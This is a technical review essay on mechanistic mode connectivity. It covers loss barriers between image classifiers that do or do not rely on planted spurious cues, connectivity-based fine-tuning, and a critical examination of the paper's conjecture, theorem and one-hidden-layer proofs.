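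Lubana and colleagues also give a short proof that a network invariant to each of two unit interventions is invariant to both at once, so testing one factor at a time is enough. In the proof, invariance means that the output never changes, even on images already altered by another intervention. The paper's own definition is weaker and only requires the average loss on one dataset to stay the same. For example, if three cues always agree in the dataset and a network takes a majority vote among them, scrambling any one cue leaves two correct votes and causes no errors, but scrambling two can change the answer. This difference matters less in the experiments, which treat each image as having two parts, the photograph and the cue.

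Two networks are *mechanistically connected* along a path if the path has no barrier on any of the counterfactual datasets that the interventions produce, whereas ordinary mode connectivity concerns only one dataset. If two networks have different mechanisms, the mechanism must change somewhere along any path between them, so no path can connect them mechanistically.

Taken literally, the definition also requires both networks to have low loss on every counterfactual dataset. That would exclude two networks that rely on the same cue, because both fail when the cue is scrambled. In practice, Lubana and colleagues count such a pair as mechanistically connected if performance on each dataset stays level along the path.

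### Three planted cues and four tests

The simplest of the three datasets uses CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. Lubana and colleagues drew a 3 × 3 pixel box on each photograph, at a position that depended on the class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. A network that used only the colour could therefore only narrow the answer to ten classes. The third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with one type of garment for each class.

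They also varied the share of training images that carried the cue. In "60% cue data", 60% of the images in each class have it. When the cue is present during training, it always indicates the correct class, so a network is never penalised for relying on it.

These cues work because networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the simplest features that predict the label, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. The position of a box is a much simpler feature than the shape of a cat. Training curves confirmed that networks relied on the cue when it was highly correlated with the label during training.

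Testing a network on four versions of the test images shows how much it relies on the photograph and how much on the cue. The table gives the expected scores for two extreme networks on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

| Test images | Change | Network that uses only the photograph | Network that uses only the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | None | Its usual accuracy | Near 100% |
| Without cue | Box removed | Its usual accuracy | Near 10% |
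| Randomized cue | Box moved to a random position | Its usual accuracy | Near 10% |
| Randomized image | Photograph swapped, box kept | Near 10% | Near 100% |

In the randomized-image test, the right answer is the class the box indicates. A high score is a bad sign because it means the network follows the box and ignores what the photograph shows.

### Curved and straight paths

Lubana and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from scratch for 100 passes through the data, using two standard architectures, VGG-13 and ResNet-18. One network in each pair learned from images with the cue and the other from images without it. They scored four paths between the two networks: a straight line, a straight line after permutation alignment, and two quadratic curves. They trained one curve's bend point on images with the cue and the other's on images without it.

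The quadratic curves connected the two networks without a barrier, but neither straight line did. This held for both architectures and all three datasets.

The networks' behaviour on the other test sets changed along the curves. Scrambling the cue did not affect accuracy at the cue-free end but greatly reduced it at the cue-reliant end. Training the bend point keeps the loss low only on the data used for that training, so the loss can rise on other data. HANS loss also changed along the curved paths between BERT copies.

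They aligned the networks with a method from Ainsworth and colleagues that matches activations, which they compared on photographs without the cue. They saw no noticeable difference in a few trials that used images with the cue instead. The method finds the best match at each layer before moving to the next, so it can miss a better overall ordering.

The barrier on the straight line may not be due entirely to the cue. Two networks trained from different random weights often have a barrier between them even when trained on the same data, and alignment may remove only part of it. This experiment paired cue-reliant networks only with cue-free ones. A control pair, such as two cue-free networks trained separately and aligned the same way, would show how much of the barrier comes from the difference in mechanism.

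### Fine-tuning away from the cue

The next experiment largely avoids the problem of neuron order, because one network in each pair is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on cue data and fine-tuned them for another 100 passes on images without the cue. They then drew a straight line between each network's weights before and after fine-tuning. They repeated this with different initial learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights) and different shares of cue data.

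With a small or medium learning rate, the two networks stayed linearly connected on images with the cue. They also responded alike to the four tests, so the fine-tuned network was still relying on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network became invariant to the cue.

When every image in the original training data carried the cue, even fine-tuning with a small learning rate produced a barrier and a change of mechanism. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network has learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so it has no other mechanism to use when the cue disappears, and fine-tuning has to build one.

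The barrier and the change of mechanism therefore appeared together, but one may not cause the other. A large learning rate moves the weights much further, which could separately create a barrier and erase the old mechanism. The perfect-cue case shows that the two can appear together without a large learning rate, but a network that has to learn the task almost from scratch probably moves a long way too.

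A later experiment in the same paper shows that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network reliant on the box. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which had the box, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 other photographs without the box. With a medium learning rate of 0.01, the network scored 75.7% on test photographs without the box, so it had clearly learned to recognize the objects. That test alone would not have revealed that the network still relied on the box. When the box was in the wrong place, accuracy fell to 23.6%, and when they swapped the photograph and kept the box, the network predicted the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

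Clothing pictures, which are more complex than a box, influenced predictions less. In the same test on Dominoes, the fine-tuned network predicted the class indicated by the clothing 56.1% of the time.

A large learning rate removes more of the reliance on the cue, but with so few clean images it also lowers accuracy on clean photographs. Lubana and colleagues compare it to training from scratch on the 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, which produced a network that was almost perfectly invariant to the box but only 47.5% accurate.

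### Conjecture 1

Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues propose Conjecture 1, which states that if two minimizers (networks with near-zero loss on a dataset) cannot be linearly connected, up to architectural symmetries, then they must be mechanistically dissimilar. Under this conjecture, a low barrier is necessary for two networks to share a mechanism, meaning that they share invariances.

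Rescaling, like reordering neurons, is an architectural symmetry. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive constant and dividing those of another by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. Lubana and colleagues set rescaling aside because ordinary training reaches only a tiny fraction of the rescaled solutions, while every ordering of the neurons is equally likely at random initialization.

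Of the two experiments, only the fine-tuning one tests the conjecture, because the pairs with a barrier could have turned out to share their invariances, but did not. In the first experiment, the networks differed in mechanism by design, so neither the presence nor the absence of a barrier could have contradicted the conjecture. That experiment tests whether a low barrier is *sufficient* for a shared mechanism, because a low barrier between two such different networks would have been a counterexample.

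The paper's warning about fine-tuning also depends on linear connectivity being sufficient for shared mechanisms. The paper argues that fine-tuned networks usually stay linearly connected to the original, so fine-tuning may leave reliance on a spurious cue intact. The support for this comes from the experiments, in which connected pairs did behave alike, and not from Conjecture 1, which only concerns pairs with a barrier. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise goes from the claim that a barrier implies different mechanisms to the suggestion that simple fine-tuning may not remove spurious features.

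Lubana and colleagues come close to claiming that linear connectivity is sufficient for similarity. Their summary table lists linear connectivity between dissimilar networks as possible only in "exceptional, but primarily theoretical" cases, such as linear systems. They also prove a restricted version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer.

### Creating a barrier on purpose

If a barrier implies a different mechanism, then forcing a barrier to appear should change the mechanism. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It starts from a cue-reliant network with weights $\theta_C$ and trains new weights $\theta$ to minimize the sum of three terms:

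$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CBFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\mathcal{D}_{NC};\theta)+\mathcal{L}_B+\tfrac{1}{K}\mathcal{L}_I.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on $\mathcal{D}_{NC}$, the 2,500 clean images. It keeps the network accurate on photographs without the cue.

The barrier term $\mathcal{L}_B$ raises the loss between the two networks on $\mathcal{D}_C$, the original training data with cues:

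$$\mathcal{L}_B=\mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\,1-\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\mathcal{D}_C;\,(1-t)\theta+t\theta_C)\,\big|.$$

At each step, the method picks a random point $t$ on the straight line from the new network to the old one and pushes the loss there towards 1. Without this target, training could increase the loss without limit. A network has a loss of 1 when it gives the correct class a probability of about 37%.

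For each of the $K$ classes, the invariance term $\mathcal{L}_I$ penalises the squared distance between the average activations in the network's second-to-last layer for images with the cue and for images without it. Because it uses class averages, the method does not need two versions of the same photograph.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data. The baselines are ordinary fine-tuning, retraining only the last layer, and retraining the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. Lubana and colleagues also ran CBFT without the barrier term and without the invariance term. A network that ignored the box would score similarly in the first three columns and about 10% in the last.

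| Method | Without cue | With cue | Randomized cue | Randomized image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (learning rate 0.01) | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93.0% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CBFT without the invariance term | 73.4% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 14.2% |

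CBFT cut accuracy on randomized images from 83.4% to 8.75%, but lowered accuracy on clean photographs by less than two percentage points. The comparison with the baselines is not quite fair, because the baselines use only the 2,500 clean images, while CBFT also reuses the 47,500 original training images during fine-tuning. The versions of CBFT with one term removed are a better comparison, because they also use both sets.

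Those versions show that the barrier term helps on CIFAR-10 but does not account for most of the improvement. Without it, accuracy on randomized images still fell to 24.4%, about four-fifths of the full drop. The network still relied somewhat on the box, which raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 93%.

The barrier term matters much more on CIFAR-100. With 60% cue data, randomized-image accuracy was 85.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.6% after CBFT without the barrier term, so the invariance term had little effect by itself. Full CBFT reduced accuracy to 14.6%, and CBFT without the invariance term reduced it to 12.5%. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that raising the loss along the linear path changes a network's mechanism.

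CBFT was less successful when the cue was more common. With 90% cue data on CIFAR-100, its accuracy on randomized images was 46.0%, and adding the cue raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 72.9%, so the network was still relying heavily on the box. Ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate scored lower on randomized images (30.9%), but it was also less accurate on clean photographs. A shortage of clean examples may explain the result. The original training data had only about 48 images per class without the box, and the clean set added another 25. On CIFAR-10, each class had ten times as many.

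### What replaces the old mechanism

A barrier can show that a mechanism has changed, but not what replaced it. On Dominoes, CBFT without the invariance term produced networks that were 66% to 75% accurate on photographs alone but only 20% to 40% accurate when the matching clothing picture was present. Lubana and colleagues interpret these networks as *anti-correlated* with the cue, meaning they learned to treat the clothing as evidence against the right answer. That would create the barrier on cue data that the method requires, but the network would still depend on the cue. Adding the invariance term largely fixed the problem, raising accuracy with the cue to between 65% and 70%.

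The other test scores suggest that anti-correlation is at most part of the explanation. A strongly anti-correlated network would score near 0% on randomized images, where the clothing gives the right answer, but these networks scored between 6% and 11%, close to chance. They also did about as badly with a random garment as with the matching one, so the clothing picture may have interfered with classification whatever garment it showed. The network trained from scratch on clean images had a milder version of this problem. Its accuracy fell from 48.5% to 31% when a clothing picture was present, whether or not the garment matched.

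Under both interpretations, the networks no longer follow the cue but are not invariant to it. By the formal definition, they may even count as mechanistically similar to the original, since changes to the clothing affect both kinds of network. Comparing accuracies shows a difference that comparing sets of invariances can miss.

### Whether the barrier causes the change

CBFT gives stronger causal evidence than a correlation across existing networks, because it changes the loss along the line and then measures the mechanism. But besides creating a barrier, the barrier term directly penalises good performance on cue-bearing images very close to the new network, because it samples points along the whole line. About 17% of the sampled points lie in the fifth of the line nearest the new network. These points also have the most influence on the new network's weights, because the method multiplies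 the gradient at each point by $1-t$.

A network that follows the cue does very well on those images, so the penalty near $t=0$ pushes it away from the cue even if the shape of the loss along the path is irrelevant. The experiments cannot separate this effect from that of a barrier in the middle of the path. CBFT also doesn't exactly match Conjecture 1, which concerns two networks with low loss on the same data, because the penalty discourages the new network from having low loss on the cue data.

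A better-controlled version of this experiment would apply the barrier term only near the middle of the line and train the new network to keep a low loss on images with the cue. If the network still became invariant to the cue, the barrier would be the more likely cause. If it kept relying on the cue, and no reordering of neurons removed the barrier, the two networks would be a counterexample to Conjecture 1.

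The opposite experiment would test whether changing a network's mechanism is enough to create a barrier. One could train a cue-reliant network to ignore the cue while keeping the loss low along the entire line between the original and the new weights. Success would show that a network can change its mechanism without creating a barrier. CBFT without the barrier term does not settle this, because nothing in it keeps the loss low along the line.

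### From planted cues to natural ones

Lubana and colleagues suggested repeating their experiments on natural images. Two suitable datasets are Waterbirds and CelebA. Researchers made Waterbirds by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes the task as telling waterbirds from landbirds, and reports that the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. CelebA is a set of photographs of faces in which hair colour is correlated with smiling.

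Classifiers can also rely heavily on these cues. *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds was 96.88% accurate overall but only 56.93% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background.

No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have measured barriers between cue-reliant and cue-free networks on Waterbirds or CelebA. Waterbirds would be easier to start with, because one can paste the same bird onto a new background. Changing only the hair colour in a CelebA photograph would require an image editor or a generative model, and the edit might alter other features.

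The results might not carry over to natural cues. A natural cue is sometimes wrong during training, which pushes the network to learn other features, whereas the planted cues were sometimes missing but never wrong. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* includes a planted cue that is closer to natural ones in this respect, a coloured border that shows the wrong class's colour in some training images. A box is also much simpler than most backgrounds, and Lubana and colleagues' proof depends on the two mechanisms differing in complexity.

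Networks trained on natural images may also use many weak cues at once. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) models them this way to explain why averaging the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy can improve out-of-distribution accuracy. In one example, the pretrained network uses two reliable features and four spurious ones, and the fine-tuned network uses one reliable feature and six spurious ones. If real networks fit this model, two networks can rely on partly different cues and still have a useful midpoint, which would be hard to reconcile with a barrier between every pair of networks that use different cues.

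Other follow-ups keep parts of the original method but drop the straight-line test. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues used planted cues to study distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". They took the Dominoes images and added a patch of random pixels whose position could also indicate the class. When it did so in both networks' training data, the student learned to use the patch and ignored the photograph and the clothing. They also made the test of similarity stricter by requiring the student and teacher to give the same outputs on the altered images, which would distinguish networks that resolve conflicts between cues differently.

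*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained parts of vision models on data with and without a spurious cue to find where reliance on the cue arises. It arose across multiple layers, with earlier layers mostly helping to encode the cue and later ones mostly responsible for losing the useful features. This may help explain why Lubana and colleagues' networks still followed the box on 57.1% of randomized images after last-layer retraining.

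### Whether the old mechanism is gone

Lubana and colleagues' four tests all measure behaviour, and a network can stop using a mechanism without losing it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that image classifiers that had apparently stopped responding to a planted trigger quickly relearned the response from a few examples. Lubana and colleagues did not test how quickly a CBFT network would start relying on the box again if it were trained again on images containing it.

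Research on *unlearning*, which tries to make a trained network forget particular examples, suggests that barriers might help answer this question. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose accuracy on the forgotten examples had fallen to around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other training examples raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. They could predict how well a network would resist this recovery using its distance from the original network in weight space and whether the two were linearly connected.

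This extends the idea behind Conjecture 1 from cues to memorized examples, and from current behaviour to what a network can easily recover. But distance and connectivity tend to change together, as they probably did in the fine-tuning experiment with large learning rates. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that total distance is too crude a measure for language models. In its account, a network resists relearning when the changes are concentrated in the weights that matter most for the forgotten material, and not in those needed for everything else. Two networks could therefore be equally far from their originals but differ greatly in how much they had really forgotten.

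*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) looks for curves between two unlearned networks along which the loss stays low on the data to be kept and high on the data to be forgotten. As with mechanistic connectivity, the networks count as connected only if behaviour along the path stays the same on more than one dataset. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) instead uses paths along which behaviour changes. It searches a curve for a network that has a low loss on ordinary images but no longer responds to a planted trigger. One search did not remove the response, so the method repeats the search with some fine-tuning between rounds. Three rounds were enough in its experiments.

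## Why reliance on different cues produces a barrier in a one-hidden-layer network

The experiments on photographs found barriers between networks that used the planted cue and networks that did not, but they do not explain why. Lubana and colleagues offer an explanation for a network simple enough to analyse by hand. The neurons that switch on for a given input depend on the cue the network uses, and averaging a neuron that is on with one that is off weakens the output. From this they derive Theorem 1, which states that no reordering of neurons can linearly connect two networks that rely on cues of different complexity.

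### The network

The network has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on. Otherwise it outputs 0. This rule is the ReLU function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=\max(0,s)$. The network's output is the average over its neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $w_j\cdot x$ is neuron $j$'s sum. Every neuron has the same positive output weight, $1/N$, and training changes only the incoming weights.

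The labels are 0 and 1, and both endpoint networks fit the training data perfectly, so $f(x)=y$ for every training example. Every neuron must then be off on every example labelled 0, because nonnegative numbers average to 0 only if they are all 0. Any difference in which neurons are on must therefore occur on examples labelled 1.

### Why a switching neuron creates a barrier

The two networks described earlier, which both compute $|x|$, show the effect. On any nonzero input, each neuron is on in one network and off in the other, and the output falls to 0 at the midpoint between their weights.

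The same thing happens in larger networks. Take one example labelled 1. Along the line from B to A, each neuron's sum moves in a straight line from its value in B, $b$, to its value in A, $a$. If $a$ and $b$ are on the same side of zero, the neuron's output also moves in a straight line. If the sum crosses zero, the output stays at 0 for part of the way and then slopes, so it dips below the straight line between its end values. It can never rise above that line:

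$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha a+(1-\alpha)b)\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b).$$

Averaging over the neurons gives an output of at most $\alpha\cdot1+(1-\alpha)\cdot1=1$. If any neuron crosses zero, the output falls below 1, because no other neuron can offset the drop.

A network's *activation pattern* for a given input is the list of neurons that are on. Lubana and colleagues state in Lemma 2 that two zero-loss networks can be linearly connected only if their activation patterns match on every training example. The converse holds for this network. If no neuron crosses zero, each neuron's output changes linearly along the path, so their average, which is 1 at both ends, stays at 1 and the loss stays at zero. Reordering the neurons can make the patterns match, as it does for the two $|x|$ networks.

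The lemma and the theorem have to exclude neurons whose sum is exactly zero. Suppose half of A's neurons have incoming weights of zero, and B's zero-weight neurons are in the other half. The midpoint network then outputs the average of A's and B's outputs, so there is no barrier no matter how different their cues are. Training from random weights rarely leaves neurons at exactly zero.

### Attributes of complexity K

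Each input contains two attributes, each of which predicts the label perfectly, and coordinates of pure noise. An attribute is a single number, and its complexity $K$ describes how the two classes are arranged along the number line. When $K=0$, one threshold separates the classes. When $K=4$, the classes alternate, so separating them takes four thresholds. Before rescaling, and ignoring a small random spread, examples labelled 1 then have the values −2, 0 and 2, while examples labelled 0 have the values −1 and 1. The $K=0$ attribute corresponds to the planted box, and the $K=4$ attribute to the animal's shape.

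### Simplicity bias

A network could fit these data using either attribute. Simplicity bias, the tendency to learn the simpler one, determines which it will use. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) proves a case of this for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. The first input coordinate equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The second is 0 when the label is −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when the label is +1, so predicting the label from it takes two thresholds. After a few training steps, the weights on the first coordinate are large, while those on the second have barely moved from their random starting values.

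This happens because each example pushes a weight in proportion to the label times the coordinate. For the first coordinate this product is always 1, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the second it is +1 and −1 equally often, or 0, so the pushes cancel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains the proof similarly, with steady gradients for the simple feature and fluctuating ones for the complex feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for linearly separable data.

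Shah and colleagues also trained standard image classifiers on pictures made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. The classifiers used only the digit, and scrambling the photographs did not change their answers. One of the classifiers reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were learnable. On synthetic data, networks even relied on a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time instead of complex ones that always predicted it.

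Lubana and colleagues' Lemma 3 generalizes these findings beyond what the proofs establish, stating that gradient descent always produces a network that is invariant to every attribute except the simplest. The simplicity bias depends on the optimizer and the amount of data, for example. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an idealized version of the Muon optimizer that lacks one form of the bias in simple linear networks. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that more training data can move networks from simple shortcuts to complex features. $K$ is also only one measure of simplicity, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several others that are not equivalent to it.

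If Lemma 3 holds, two networks trained in the ordinary way on the same data will rely on the same attribute. The two networks in each pair in Theorem 1 must therefore be trained on different data, for example with the simpler attribute scrambled for one of them.

### From activation patterns to Theorem 1

The remaining step, Lemma 4, is that networks relying on attributes of different complexity cannot have matching activation patterns. Lubana and colleagues argue that if a network uses an attribute of complexity $K$, each of its neurons is on for a fraction $1/(2K)$ of examples. Neurons from networks with different $K$ would then have to differ in activation on some examples. But the researchers do not derive this fraction, and it is undefined at $K=0$, one of the two cases in their experiment.

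The same conclusion follows from a different argument if each network's neurons depend only on that network's attribute. A neuron that depends on the $K=4$ attribute is on to one side of a threshold and off on the other, so if it is in the same state at −2 and 2, it is in that state everywhere in between. If every neuron were like this, the output would be a straight line from −2 to 2 and could not alternate between 1 and 0. So at least one neuron must be in different states at −2 and 2, which are both values for examples labelled 1. In the other network, no neuron changes state when only the $K=4$ attribute changes, so no reordering of neurons can make the two networks' on/off patterns match.

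A more serious problem is that the network as defined cannot use the $K=4$ attribute at all, even though this argument and Lemma 2 appear to prove the theorem. Each neuron's output is convex, so the average of the neurons is also convex, and its value at 0 cannot exceed the average of its values at −1 and 1. Those values are both 0, so the network cannot output the correct label of 1 at 0. The same is true for every $K$ above zero. The network might memorize a finite training set through the noise coordinates, but then it would not be relying on the attribute.

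Taken literally, Theorem 1 describes pairs of networks that do not exist. Allowing negative output weights would let the network use complex attributes, and Shah and colleagues' proof assumes output weights of both signs, but Lemma 2 requires all output weights to be positive.

### The 512-neuron experiment

Lubana and colleagues tested the theorem on networks with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 50,000 examples with 128 coordinates each. Some networks could learn only the $K=0$ attribute because the other was scrambled, some could learn only the $K=4$ attribute, and some could learn either. The networks that could learn either used only the simpler $K=0$ attribute. Scrambling the $K=4$ attribute did not change their loss, while scrambling the $K=0$ attribute raised it by about 19 times its original value.

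They then measured barriers on 10,000 examples in which both attributes predicted the label.

| Attributes available in training | Attributes used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $K=0$ only; both | Same ($K=0$) | Connected without reordering |
| $K=4$ only; $K=4$ only, new random start | Same ($K=4$) | Connected after reordering |
| $K=4$ only; $K=0$ only or both | Different | Barrier, even after reordering |

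These results are better evidence than the proof. Unlike the photograph experiments, they include a control with pairs of separately trained networks that use the same cue, and reordering did connect those pairs. The networks also clearly learned the $K=4$ attribute, so they probably differed from the network in the proof, perhaps by having some negative output weights.

In the experiment, networks that used different attributes always used attributes of different complexity, so either difference could explain the barrier. Training two networks on different $K=4$ attributes would separate these explanations.

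### The theorem is the converse of the conjecture

Lubana and colleagues present Theorem 1 as verifying Conjecture 1 in a simplified setting, but the two statements run in opposite directions. The theorem is that if two networks use attributes of different complexity, there is a barrier between them. The conjecture is that if there is a barrier, the networks use different mechanisms. The theorem does not establish this, because it does not rule out barriers with other causes.

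The theorem therefore supports the claim that a low barrier is *sufficient* for a shared mechanism, at least when the alternative is a mechanism of different complexity. *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, makes this claim directly in its abstract, saying that linearly connected networks are mechanistically similar. Conjecture 1 is that a low barrier is *necessary* for a shared mechanism.

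Proving the conjecture for this network would also require assuming that two networks with the same invariances have matching activation patterns after some reordering. The converse of Lemma 2 would then guarantee a line without a barrier.

The premise is false for zero-loss networks in general. Consider two networks that take inputs $p$ and $q$ and have three neurons each. Network A's neurons apply ReLU to $p$, $q$ and $-(p+q)$, while network B's apply it to $-p$, $-q$ and $p+q$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)=s$, the total for A minus the total for B is $p+q-(p+q)=0$. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input and share every invariance. Yet at $p=q=1.5$, A has two active neurons and B has one. No reordering of the neurons can match these activation patterns, so a barrier always remains.

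Lubana and colleagues intend the conjecture only for networks that ordinary training finds, and training may never produce such a pair. Reordering did connect the two $K=4$ networks in their experiment, which suggests that the premise sometimes holds in practice. But there is also reason to doubt it, because two networks could ignore the same attribute in their outputs while their neurons respond to it in different ways. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that, in networks trained on the digit-and-photograph task, the leading components of the weights do respond to the photographs.

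Later theory has not filled this gap. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a result about barriers in one-hidden-layer networks, but makes no claim about straight-line paths.

### Output weights of both signs

Most networks have both positive and negative output weights, and Lemma 2 fails for them. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights and output weights of +1 and −1, so their contributions always cancel. If A and B each contain such a pair, the pair can be on in A and off in B without affecting the output anywhere on the line.

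Exact cancellation is contrived, but in a wide network many neurons might cancel approximately. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that averaging separately trained networks works better as the networks get wider, until the average performs as well as the originals without reordering their neurons. Whatever the cause, successful averaging does not always require matching neurons.

The converse of the lemma also fails once output weights can vary. For example, one single-neuron network might have incoming and output weights of 1, while another has an incoming weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1. Both return any positive input unchanged, and their activation patterns match. But the midpoint network has weights of 5.5 and 0.55, so it multiplies positive inputs by about 3. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*,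 proved that this kind of rescaling can create arbitrarily large barriers, even if the neurons of the last hidden layer can be reordered. They suggest, as Lubana and colleagues do, that ordinary training reaches few of these solutions.

This example contradicts Lubana and colleagues' statement that matching activation patterns are enough for deeper networks too. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) proves a related result for deeper ReLU networks, but the result requires a condition on the pair of networks as well as one on how ReLU acts on their mixed activations.

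### Equal averages do not mean equal patterns

Comparing full activation patterns under every reordering is impractical, so Lubana and colleagues instead compare the fraction of neurons that are on in each network for each example, and call the result the Wasserstein-1 distance. They state in Corollary 1 that a small distance implies that some reordering will connect the networks.

Equal fractions guarantee a matching order for any single example, but the same order has to work for all examples. Suppose each network has two neurons and there are two examples, both labelled 1. In A, one neuron is on for both examples and the other for neither. In B, each neuron is on for a different example. Half of each network's neurons are on for each example, so the distance is zero, but no neuron in B can match the one in A that is on for both. If every sum is 2 when the neuron is on and −2 when it is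 off, both networks output 1 on both examples, but the midpoint network outputs 0 on one of them, whichever order is used. A small distance therefore does not establish that the patterns match, although a large one rules this out.

### Different attributes of equal complexity

Theorem 1 does not cover networks that use different attributes of the same complexity. Two $K=0$ attributes that always agree can switch the same neurons on and off, so networks relying on different ones can be linearly connected. Lubana and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but argue that it will not happen in practice. They cite proofs that gradient descent moves toward the solution with the largest margin, or gap between the classes. Such a solution uses every equally simple attribute. For example, if two attributes both equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a boundary based on one of them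 is 1 unit from each class, while a boundary based on both is about 1.4 units away. A network trained where both attributes are available would therefore use both, so a second network would have no separate mechanism to learn.

This argument is reasonable for linear classifiers, where the theory is strongest, but Shah and colleagues' results suggest that it does not extend to more complex attributes. They used data with many attributes, each with five alternating regions ($K=4$ in Lubana and colleagues' terms), and found that separately trained networks relied on different attributes because of their random starting weights. The argument also fits poorly with Lemma 3, since a network with the largest possible margin would use the complex attributes as well as the simple one. And it does not apply when networks are trained on different data, which is how Lubana and colleagues made their dissimilar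 pairs.

However, the exception may be narrower than they suggest, applying mainly to attributes that a single threshold can separate. Two $K=4$ attributes can agree about the label while taking different values within a class, such as −2 for one and 2 for the other. A network that uses the first must have neurons that change state with it, while a network that uses only the second has none. The two networks' activation patterns would therefore differ even though the attributes are equally complex.

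Lubana and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning may be able to switch between the spurious mechanism and the desired one without crossing a barrier if the two are about equally complex, but that it has to cross one if the desired mechanism is more complex.

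## How training history fixes the basin and the strategy

Theorem 1 attributes barriers to the cues that networks use, but barriers also depend on how much training two networks have shared. Networks that split late in training usually have no barrier between them, and they tend to behave alike because most of their learning happened before the split. Since shared training produces both effects, the absence of a barrier helps to predict similar behavior without causing it. It is a poor predictor for networks that have not shared any training.

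One objection to inferring strategies from loss barriers is that linear connectivity and shared behaviour may have a common cause. If shared training produces both, they can be correlated even if neither depends directly on the other. The correlation would still be useful for comparing networks trained in similar ways, but it might not hold for networks with different training histories.

### Branching from a common checkpoint

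In the standard experiment on shared training, published in 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. For many values of $k$, they measured how much the error rose along the line between the two copies' final weights.

The barrier shrank as $k$ grew. On CIFAR-10, it became negligible when the copies split after 2,000 of 63,000 training steps for ResNet-20 and after 1,000 for VGG-16. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, ResNet-50 had to complete about 20% of its training before the split.

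Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which could have explained the result. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for the full length after the split, whatever the value of $k$, and restarted the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from before, so the result depended on the state of the network at the split, not on the training time remaining.

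In 2026, Lanzillotta and Hofmann repeated the experiment with small networks that classify handwritten digits. Many more neurons kept the same on/off state along the line between sibling networks than along the line between independently trained ones. In the one-hidden-layer network, a neuron that switches state creates a barrier, so shared training may prevent barriers by giving networks similar activation patterns. Lanzillotta and Hofmann call the study preliminary and do not establish how training produces the similarity.

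*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes the opposite intervention, which disrupts training with random changes to the weights. As these changes grew, the barrier between the final networks rose, and the leading components of their weight matrices stopped matching. The paper concludes that this match is related to linear connectivity. But the intervention changed the training history, which could have caused the two effects separately.

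### Pretrained and random starting weights

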